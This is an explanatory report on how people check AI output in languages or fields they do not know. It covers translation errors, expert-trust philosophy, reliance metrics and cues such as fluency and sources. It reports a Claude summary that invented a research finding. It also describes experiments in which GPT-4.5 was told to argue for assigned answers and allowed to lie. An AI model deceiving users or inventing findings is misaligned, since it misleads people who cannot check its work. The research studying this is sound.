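# How people verify AI outputs in languages or fields they do not know

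## What it means to be unable to check an AI's output

People often use AI systems for work they could not do themselves. A tenant might use a translation app to read a landlord's message, or a manager might ask a chatbot to summarise research in a field they never studied. Because they do not know the language or field, they also cannot tell whether the output is right. Researchers in machine translation, human-computer interaction and philosophy have studied this problem, mostly asking what such people can still do to check the output and how many errors those checks would catch.

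In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. According to the summary, produced in April 2026, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change, held with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It contains nothing about memory and no 27% figure, and the summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth noticed the errors only because of having co-written the paper, since the prose was fluent and a precise figure makes a claim seem checked. Another reader could have caught the invention by opening the paper, but not from the summary alone. In Illingworth's experience, newer models have largely stopped inventing references, and the errors that remain are overclaims, such as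 reporting a correlation as a cause. An outsider would probably find those harder to spot.

### Why a person may be unable to check

The most obvious obstacle is not knowing the language. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* that people mostly use machine translation because they are not fluent in one of the two languages. One of the 20 US clinicians they interviewed used Google Translate only for Spanish, where the clinician could tell whether the result was correct. Errors can look harmless. They cite an earlier test in which an instruction to hold a kidney medicine until speaking with the kidney doctor was translated into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it.

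Even two people talking to each other can miss such an error. In *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022), pairs of participants role-played conversations through Google Translate. One participant, as a parent, wrote in English that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about experience with allergies. An Igbo speaker playing the nanny took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn and answered, in effect, "I can handle them." The parent took this as reassurance about the allergy and moved on. The Igbo speaker, who also knew English, discovered the mistake only on seeing the original messages afterwards.

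A person can also read every word of an output without knowing the field. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives two examples of questions that non-specialists cannot reliably answer: whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound, and whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Asking for the reasoning may not help. A 2022 Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, gives the hypothetical example of a physician who explains how she chose a cancer treatment, down to doses and timings. The patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise that her evidence supports the plan. People seem partly aware of their limits. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem and 59.1% the answer to a complex one. These figures measure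 confidence, and actual ability could be lower.

Specialists may also be unable to check an output, because it is too long. A programmer who could judge any line of a program may not have time to read a hundred thousand lines. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that if an AI-written mathematical proof is short enough for people to inspect, they could have verified it informally, and if it is too long, they must trust the system they were trying to evaluate. This argument is too strong for proofs in a formal language, because a separate program can check every step at any length, but it holds for most long outputs.

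Sometimes the correct answer is not available to compare with the output. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, uses the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Omissions raise a similar difficulty. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying AI answers in food science, notes that the tool cannot reveal a gap when the system did not retrieve relevant information and the user does not know about it.

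These obstacles call for different remedies. A bilingual colleague removes the language barrier, and a specialist provides the missing knowledge of the field. When there is too much output to check, more time or a well-chosen sample helps. A more qualified reader does not help when nobody can determine the truth.

### Verifying an output and relying on it

Verifying an output means finding out whether it is right. People can rely on an output, that is, act on it, without verifying it. In the study by Deng and colleagues, some clinicians used Google Translate when no interpreter was available, one of them "out of sheer desperation". They were more willing to use it to take a medical history than to obtain a patient's consent, for which they called an interpreter. They could verify the translation no better in one case than in the other, but the consequences of a mistake and the available alternatives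 differed.

Whether people try to verify an AI's output depends partly on what they know. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants reported always verifying what a language model gave them, 51% reported doing so selectively, and 11% reported never doing so. One participant verified only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. This works for people who know the subject, because wrong answers tend to look wrong to them. Another participant was more likely to verify an answer if it seemed illogical, if a mistake would have a large impact, or if they didn't know enough to judge it themselves. Novices need the last two reasons, because a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field may seem logical to them.

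Researchers judge reliance by comparing what a person did with whether the output was right, which gives four outcomes.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts all advice never under-relies, and someone who rejects all of it never over-relies, but neither is telling correct advice from incorrect advice. This is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates appropriate reliance from simpler measures, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer, which is desirable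 only when that answer is correct.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people followed or overrode an AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. The advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants who saw only the AI's overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, so they acted appropriately in 61.8% of trials. Always following the AI would have been appropriate in 75%. A richer display, which added explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of data, raised participants' figure to 66.9%, but it did so by making them more compliant. They followed more of the right advice (77.4%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

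Many studies ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice, and incorrect self-reliance as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. Errors can be rare under this design. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These low error rates may not carry over to people with the least knowledge, such as someone who cannot read Igbo and so has no translation of their own to compare with the AI's.

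### What a passed check is worth

A check is any procedure that leads a user to accept an output or hold it back. It might be a second reading, a search for the source, or just a feeling that the answer sounds right. Three numbers determine how much it is worth. The error rate *e* is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The miss rate *m* is the share of wrong outputs that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of right outputs that it holds back. The probability that an output is wrong even though it passed is then

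$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{e \cdot m}{e \cdot m + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is the number of wrong outputs that pass the check divided by the number of all outputs that pass. If 1,000 outputs have an error rate of 10%, and the check has a miss rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 20%, then 50 of the 100 wrong outputs pass, as do 720 of the 900 right ones. So 50 of the 770 accepted outputs are wrong, or about 6.5%. The check catches half the errors but lowers the user's risk only from 10% to 6.5%. It also holds back 180 right outputs along with the 50 wrong ones, so nearly four in five of its alarms are false.

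A check can catch errors and still be uninformative. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, and a check passes 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 720 right and 80 wrong outputs pass, and the risk of error among them is 10%, the same as before the check. In general, the user learns nothing from a pass when the miss rate *m* equals 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate. This is easy for the user to overlook because the check still rejects some outputs. A check can even do harm. If wrong answers tend to be more polished than right ones and the user accepts whatever is polished, accepted answers are more likely to be wrong than unchecked ones. With a miss rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the risk among accepted outputs rises to about 11%.

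The same arithmetic applies to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* if the participants' decision to follow or override the AI counts as the check. With the overall advice alone, the AI was wrong 25% of the time (*e*), and participants followed 56.2% of its wrong advice (*m*) and overrode 32.2% of its correct advice (*f*). About 22% of the advice they followed was therefore wrong, so their judgement reduced the risk by only about three percentage points. The share was also about 22% with the richer display, so the additional information did not reduce the risk further.

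The result also depends heavily on *e*. If 40% of outputs are wrong, about 29% of those that pass the check from the first example will still be wrong. A user who learned to trust a check on an easy language pair could keep trusting it on a harder one without noticing that *e* has risen. Deng and colleagues similarly worry that users may not lower their trust when they switch to a language with weaker machine translation.

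Someone who cannot check an output usually does not know *e*, *m* or *f* either. Estimating these values requires outputs already sorted into right and wrong, and the user lacks the knowledge to sort them.

### Goldman's novice and the experts

Long before language models, philosophers studied this problem in the case of laypeople who must choose between experts. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way to know whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice has to judge the experts instead of the claim. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the arguments the experts give, agreement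 by other experts, appraisal by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the AI version the "subject/2-AI" problem, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Whether an AI system can be an expert is disputed. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that it cannot have genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend a weaker analogy between AI and experts, on which an AI can still be a source of epistemic authority and trust. Either way, users have to decide what to accept, so Goldman's list is worth applying to AI. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies it to a single model rather than two rivals, which is closer to how most people use AI.

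Judging an output by how well the AI argues for it is the least reliable of these checks. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from watching one expert answer every objection while the other could not, but he warned that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge. DuVall observes that a language model immediately answers nearly every objection, whether or not the answer is true. Right and wrong outputs therefore pass this check about equally often. In practice it may be worse than no check, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that AI-written explanations made people rely more on the AI and made them worse at detecting wrong answers.

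Interests and biases still matter, but a novice learns less from them when the source is a language model. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can find out who paid for a study. DuVall argues that language models unavoidably have bias from their training data and that their owners' interests can also shape their outputs. That is a reason for some caution about every model, but it seldom helps a novice judge a particular answer.

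Agreement by other experts is still partly useful for judging an AI's output. DuVall expects a standard model to follow the consensus in its training data, which helps where the consensus is sound. But Goldman cautions that agreement adds no evidence when one source merely repeats another, and models may often repeat each other.

Appraisal by third parties works better. In DuVall's example, a number theorist can examine a model's answers in number theory and vouch for them, though the approval has to rest on the outputs because a model has no degree or career to inspect. The clinicians in the study by Deng and colleagues wanted this kind of assurance, and several said they would trust a translation tool more if a medical society had vetted it. Levy objects that a novice must then know which appraisers to trust, which repeats the original problem. He objects to the rest of Goldman's criteria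 for the same reason, because applying them well takes the expertise they were supposed to replace. His objection is strongest for his main cases, long public disputes such as the one over climate change, where well-credentialed people on one side may be trying to mislead. A hospital choosing a translation tool has an easier task because it can pay bilingual staff to test one.

Goldman thought track records gave novices their best hope of judging experts, because a statement only specialists can check (esoteric) may later become one anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must have some method, even if the novice never understands it. DuVall sees no barrier in principle to a model earning trust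 this way. However, the record has to measure whether the model's answers are correct. Levy remarks that a layperson can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working as designed or producing nonsense, but the summary with the invented 27% would pass that test.

A track record is also harder to extend from one machine to another than from one person to another. Goldman allows a novice to extend trust from proven experts to those they have trained, whereas DuVall holds that expertise does not carry over from one domain or model to another, so a user would have to start again with each. Even a long, relevant record, like an appraisal, mainly provides an estimate of *e*, the error rate for answers of that kind. It cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong. To build a record, the user also has to learn afterwards which answers were right, and many users never do.

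## How trust forms when no one learns whether the answers were right

A user can build a track record for an AI system only if they learn whether its answers were correct after relying on them. Someone who compares weather forecasts with the weather gets this ground-truth feedback every day.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard model of how a rational user would learn from such feedback. The user's starting belief works like a memory of imaginary past answers, *a* of them right and *b* wrong. After the user sees *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the accuracy to expect is

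$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+r+w}$$

Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten answers, eight right (*a*) and two wrong (*b*). If the user then learns that only four of the next ten answers were right, the estimate should fall to 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the user never learns which ones were right, the counts of new right and wrong answers (*r* and *w*) stay at zero and the estimate stays at 80%, whether the user has seen ten answers or a thousand. The user could still learn something from the answers themselves, but only if wrong ones look different to that user from right ones.

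Even with feedback, people learn more slowly than this. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rational rate, so in the example above they would end up near 70%. A single failure can also count for too much. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust grew as they watched a system perform accurately, but dropped just after it did worse than they would have done alone. This drop hurt their later results because the system was better than they were on average.

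Outside experiments, feedback is often missing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons besides users' lack of knowledge. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical and political questions never get settled. Sometimes the decision itself prevents people from learning the outcome. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and never finds out how that applicant would have done. Feedback can also mislead. In Robertson and Díaz's role-play, the parent took the nanny's reply as a sign that the nanny had understood the message about the allergy.

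### An adviser that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance on an AI adviser changes with its record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The questions were so hard that students got about half right, no better than guessing.

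Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

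The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the test harder for the adviser by using a fifth question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. This experiment left out the adviser that was right half the time.

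**Share of participants who switched to the AI adviser's answer on the fifth question**

| Adviser's record so far | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

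When students received feedback, the adviser's record strongly affected whether they followed its advice. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it does not mean that students preferred the worse adviser.

Feedback did not prevent every mistake. The 67% who followed the adviser with the perfect record had good reason to, but they gave up a correct answer by doing so. Among unsure students who had just seen four errors in a row, 61% still switched, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers would expect by chance. Those students rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than they said they trusted it.

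Students relied heavily on the advisers from the start. In Experiment 1, when the always-wrong adviser disagreed with students on the first question, 56% of them adopted its answer, and by the fourth question 35% did. For the half-right adviser, the share fell from 77% to 54%. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these models on evidence of error more than they gain it on evidence of success. The share did rise for the always-right adviser in Experiment 1, from 80% to 95%, but a similar rise in Experiment 4, from 83% to 90%, was not significant.

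Students without feedback did notice some of the adviser's errors. When it disagreed with them on the early questions of Experiment 3, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet the students who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This partial resistance also depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across the four experiments, the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident and about one point among people who were 50% confident. People who use AI because they do not know a subject are more like the second group.

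Experiment 4 compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. The participants were US adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. People ended up with the AI's assigned answer in 83% of conversations and with the human's in 65%, counting conversations in which they had agreed from the start. On first questions where the participant and adviser disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. A perfect record also helped the AI more. On the last question, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while for human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. But the human advisers were laypeople arguing for an assigned side, often against their own first answer, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The experiment shows that people follow an AI more than another layperson, but it didn't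 test how they would respond to a doctor or a professional translator.

If people's reliance on AI stays roughly where it starts, differences in their starting points matter more. Biswas and colleagues found that people who generally trust automation initially estimated AI accuracy to be higher, as did people with higher AI literacy. In the Jones experiments, students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Self-rated expertise in the subject made no difference, but few of the students rated themselves as advanced. Expertise may matter more among working professionals. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed AI output critically, while novices more often copied it or handed the task to the AI.

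The percentages in the table do not estimate how often people follow wrong advice in daily life, because real assistants are not wrong every time and their makers do not tell them to argue for false answers. The students also came from one US university, received no reward for accuracy and had five short conversations in a single session. The finding that the adviser's record had no effect without feedback is better supported, because it appeared in two experiments, one of them randomised. But the adviser agreed with each student on exactly half of the first four questions, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them, as users often can.

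### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Without feedback, people use how often a model agrees with them to judge it. Lu and Yin asked 301 online workers to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones most people feel confident about. Three versions of a model gave advice on these cases. All three were 70% accurate, but they differed in whether they agreed with the majority's prediction in 40%, 70% or 100% of cases. All the workers then received identical advice on ten cases where people tend to feel unsure. Those who had seen more agreement followed this advice more, including when it was wrong.

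Whether agreement is a good guide depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a user is right on a share *p* of the two-option questions they feel confident about, a model is right on a share *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on a share

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model on 82% of questions and with a 70% accurate model on 66%, a noticeable difference. But in the Jones experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. A user who is right only 55% of the time, as those people were, will agree with the better model on 54% of questions and with the worse one on 52%. Nobody would notice that difference, so this user could learn almost nothing about which model is better from how often they agree with each.

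An overall accuracy figure can replace this guesswork. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Workers then relied on the model more when the figure was higher, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a consistent effect. But such a figure applies only to the kind of case on which it was measured.

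### From familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones

Users often judge an AI on tasks they understand and then rely on it for tasks they do not. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI's help. Participants judged how much to trust the AI on unfamiliar items by how well it did on familiar ones. This works if the AI is about equally good at both.

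In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made an early attempt to measure how seeing one of a language model's answers changes what people expect of its others. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the change could be a mistake. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got that question wrong.

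Vafa and colleagues used nearly 19,000 such judgements to estimate how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched best for a user willing to rely on any answer that was more likely right than wrong, but worst for a cautious user who required a 99% chance, because people who saw it succeed expected too much of it elsewhere. The margin was small (GPT-4 scored 0.379, against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca). All eight models are now old, but newer ones give users even more successes to generalise from.

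In a later study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to win 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones, because errors on simple tasks make the tool harder to predict. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. People seem to have formed a general impression of how good the tool was.

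General impressions also carry over between tasks. In the 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who finished one task with an estimate of the assistant's accuracy ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. The assistant's accuracy differed by task, so a rational user would have started afresh with each one.

A first impression of an AI assistant can also carry over from one language to another. In a small 2025 study by Biswas and colleagues, 32 bilingual writers used an assistant to write charity advertisements in English and Spanish. Those who began in Spanish, the assistant's weaker language, used its drafting feature 10 times in English, compared with 28 times for those who began in English. Writers who began in English went on to use it more in Spanish. These writers could read both drafts and judge the assistant separately in each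 language. A user who reads only English cannot correct a first impression this way.

### A tool tested in English

The risk of extending trust from English to another language depends on the model and the language. Models tend to be least accurate in less-resourced languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from. *HealMed* (2026) compared medical accuracy in six well-resourced languages, including English, with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for five proprietary models, but 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B-thinking, the most accurate of the other models.

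Gaps in translation can be larger. In *M-GATE* (2026), models averaged 0.85 for well-resourced languages and 0.51 for less-resourced ones, though the best recent models reached about 0.74 for less-resourced languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored translations through sequences of languages. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 91.0 on well-resourced sequences and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7.

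These gaps are shrinking. The average for less-resourced languages in *M-GATE* rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, so someone who gave up on AI translation into such a language a few years ago may now be rejecting good translations. Some of the measured gap can come from the test itself. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that models that were nearly perfect in English seemed to do much worse even in French, by 17.6% for GPT-5, but that translation errors and evaluation details skew such results.

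A nurse who reads English but not Zulu might test a health assistant on 50 English questions with known answers and find that it gets 45 right. The nurse then uses it to answer patients in Zulu, expecting about 100 errors in every 1,000 answers. If accuracy falls by 5.5 percentage points, the largest gap among the proprietary models in *HealMed*, there will be 155 errors, and a fall of 21.7 points would raise that to 317.

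Even with a check, the nurse would underestimate the error rate. The check in the earlier example misses half of all errors and holds back a fifth of right answers. Using it, the nurse would expect 6.5% of the answers that pass to be wrong, but the true figure would be about 10% with the smaller drop and 22% with the larger. These figures assume the check works as well in Zulu as in English, which is unlikely for someone who cannot read Zulu.

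Suppose a colleague who speaks Zulu marks 20 of the assistant's Zulu answers and finds 14 right, or 70%. If the nurse adds these to the English results, the combined record is 59 right out of 70, or 84%, which still looks good. The 70% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 answers, but it is for the right language. The more English questions the nurse has tested, the more pooling hides the Zulu result. After 500 English questions with the same 90% success rate, adding the 20 Zulu answers would lower the combined figure by less than one point.

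## Judging an answer by its fluency, confidence, explanations and sources

Unlike the nurse with 20 marked Zulu answers, most users have no record of how often the AI is right, so they judge an answer by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, what reasons it gives and whether it lists sources. Like any check, each of these cues helps only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

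### Fluency

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long scored fluency (whether the output reads well in the target language) separately from adequacy (whether it keeps the original meaning). A reader who knows only the target language can judge fluency but not adequacy. In a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, clumsy wording lowered people's trust in a translation more than a wrong meaning did.

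Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, followed that pilot with a study of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors read four Spanish messages from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation, and chose which of two photos showed the place she described. Two of the four translations contained errors. For some visitors the errors were clumsy but harmless, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." For other visitors the errors pointed to the wrong photo. In one message the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a photo of a decorated floor. The translation was an instruction to write them, which matched a photo of a wall of sticky notes.

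Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy wording but not the wrong meanings. The 63 visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in the researchers' earlier test. Visitors without strong Spanish chose the wrong photo more often when the translation misled them, and the type of error did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choice. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users often accept a translation because they don't know what else to do, not because they believe it is correct.

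Judging translations by their fluency also produced false alarms. After the task, visitors who had seen clumsy but harmless errors rated their willingness to use the translator again at 2.81 out of 5, and those who had seen misleading errors rated it at 2.90, which is not a significant difference. Visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, so they could have told the two kinds of error apart by their consequences.

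Fluency is no more reliable as a guide to essays and summaries. Polished prose used to take education and editing, so it was a rough sign of competence, but AI can now produce it with almost no effort from the user. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people without expert knowledge to rate short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). They had invented the content of some, including a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed, and matched them to the true ones in length and tone. Without any label, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed."

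In that comparison, the unlabelled true summaries were all about quantum computing and the unlabelled false ones were about silk or matcha, so a difference between topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false. Still, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with evaluators recognising fewer of a chatbot's errors as its answers became more fluent and plausible.

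### Stated confidence

If a model's answers began with "I'm certain" when they were almost always right and "I think" when they were often wrong, a user could tell from the wording how far to trust them. Calibration is this match between stated confidence and accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how well calibrated models' wording was and how much people relied on it.

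Researchers gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts told the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Speakers of each language rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and the researchers trained a classifier on these ratings to sort the Llama phrases.

In English, GPT-4o got 81% of all questions right and 89% of those it answered with a strong phrase, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was correct. For the larger Llama model, the figures were 67% and 64%, so accepting only its strongly worded answers would not have improved a user's accuracy. The smaller Llama was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded answers in English and 77% of those in German.

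The wording also followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, whose speakers often hedge, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Yet its accuracy was almost the same in both, at 77% and 76%. Someone who judged by the wording would have thought the model much more reliable in Mandarin.

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. They saw only the beginning of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers measured risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong phrases by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

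| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong phrases that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Risk of relying on a wrong, strongly worded answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including phrases that expressed doubt. They may have discounted the expressions of doubt because hedging is so common in Japanese. French and German speakers treated weak and moderate phrases about the same as their English equivalents. A warning that works in English may therefore be less effective even when translated accurately.

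The risk figures assume that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable for someone who cannot tell them apart. But the figures cover only strongly worded answers, which are less common in Japanese, so they do not show that Japanese users face the highest risk overall. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated. How models answer by default may matter more than any of these phrases, because models seldom expressed doubt unless prompted, and people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

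### Explanations and contradictions

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman warned that a smooth argument is a poor sign of knowledge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how much chatbots' explanations affect people. They first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person ended up agreeing with it. Participants said they paid attention to explanations, contradictions within them, and sources.

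The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, either alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open the sources but not search the web, and they never learned which answers were right.

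| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong | Share of agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 51% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 48% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 49% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful check should. But the last column is close to 50% in every row, which people would have scored by accepting every answer. Participants who saw only the answer did slightly worse than that because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

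Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates. They would have answered 63% of questions correctly with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would beat sources because people accept more answers when they see explanations, and most of the answers would be right. A company that measured only its users' average accuracy could conclude that explanations were the better check, even though users with explanations accepted more of the wrong answers.

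Contradictions in an explanation were a more useful sign that the answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One of the three said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones.

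This cue suits people who don't know a subject, because noticing that 213 is about half of 430 takes no knowledge of Brazil. But someone who caught every contradiction would still have rejected only a quarter of the wrong explanations, and most participants accepted the answer even when the text they were shown contained a contradiction. The comparison also rests on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. In long or technical answers, people may need specialist knowledge to see that two statements conflict.

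### Displayed sources

The sources in the Theta experiment were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some of the benefit therefore came from the minority who read them. But a displayed list of links can look equally convincing whether or not it supports the answer.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, showing participants answers from Google's AI search on topics including gun control, vaccines and climate change. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people with less education.

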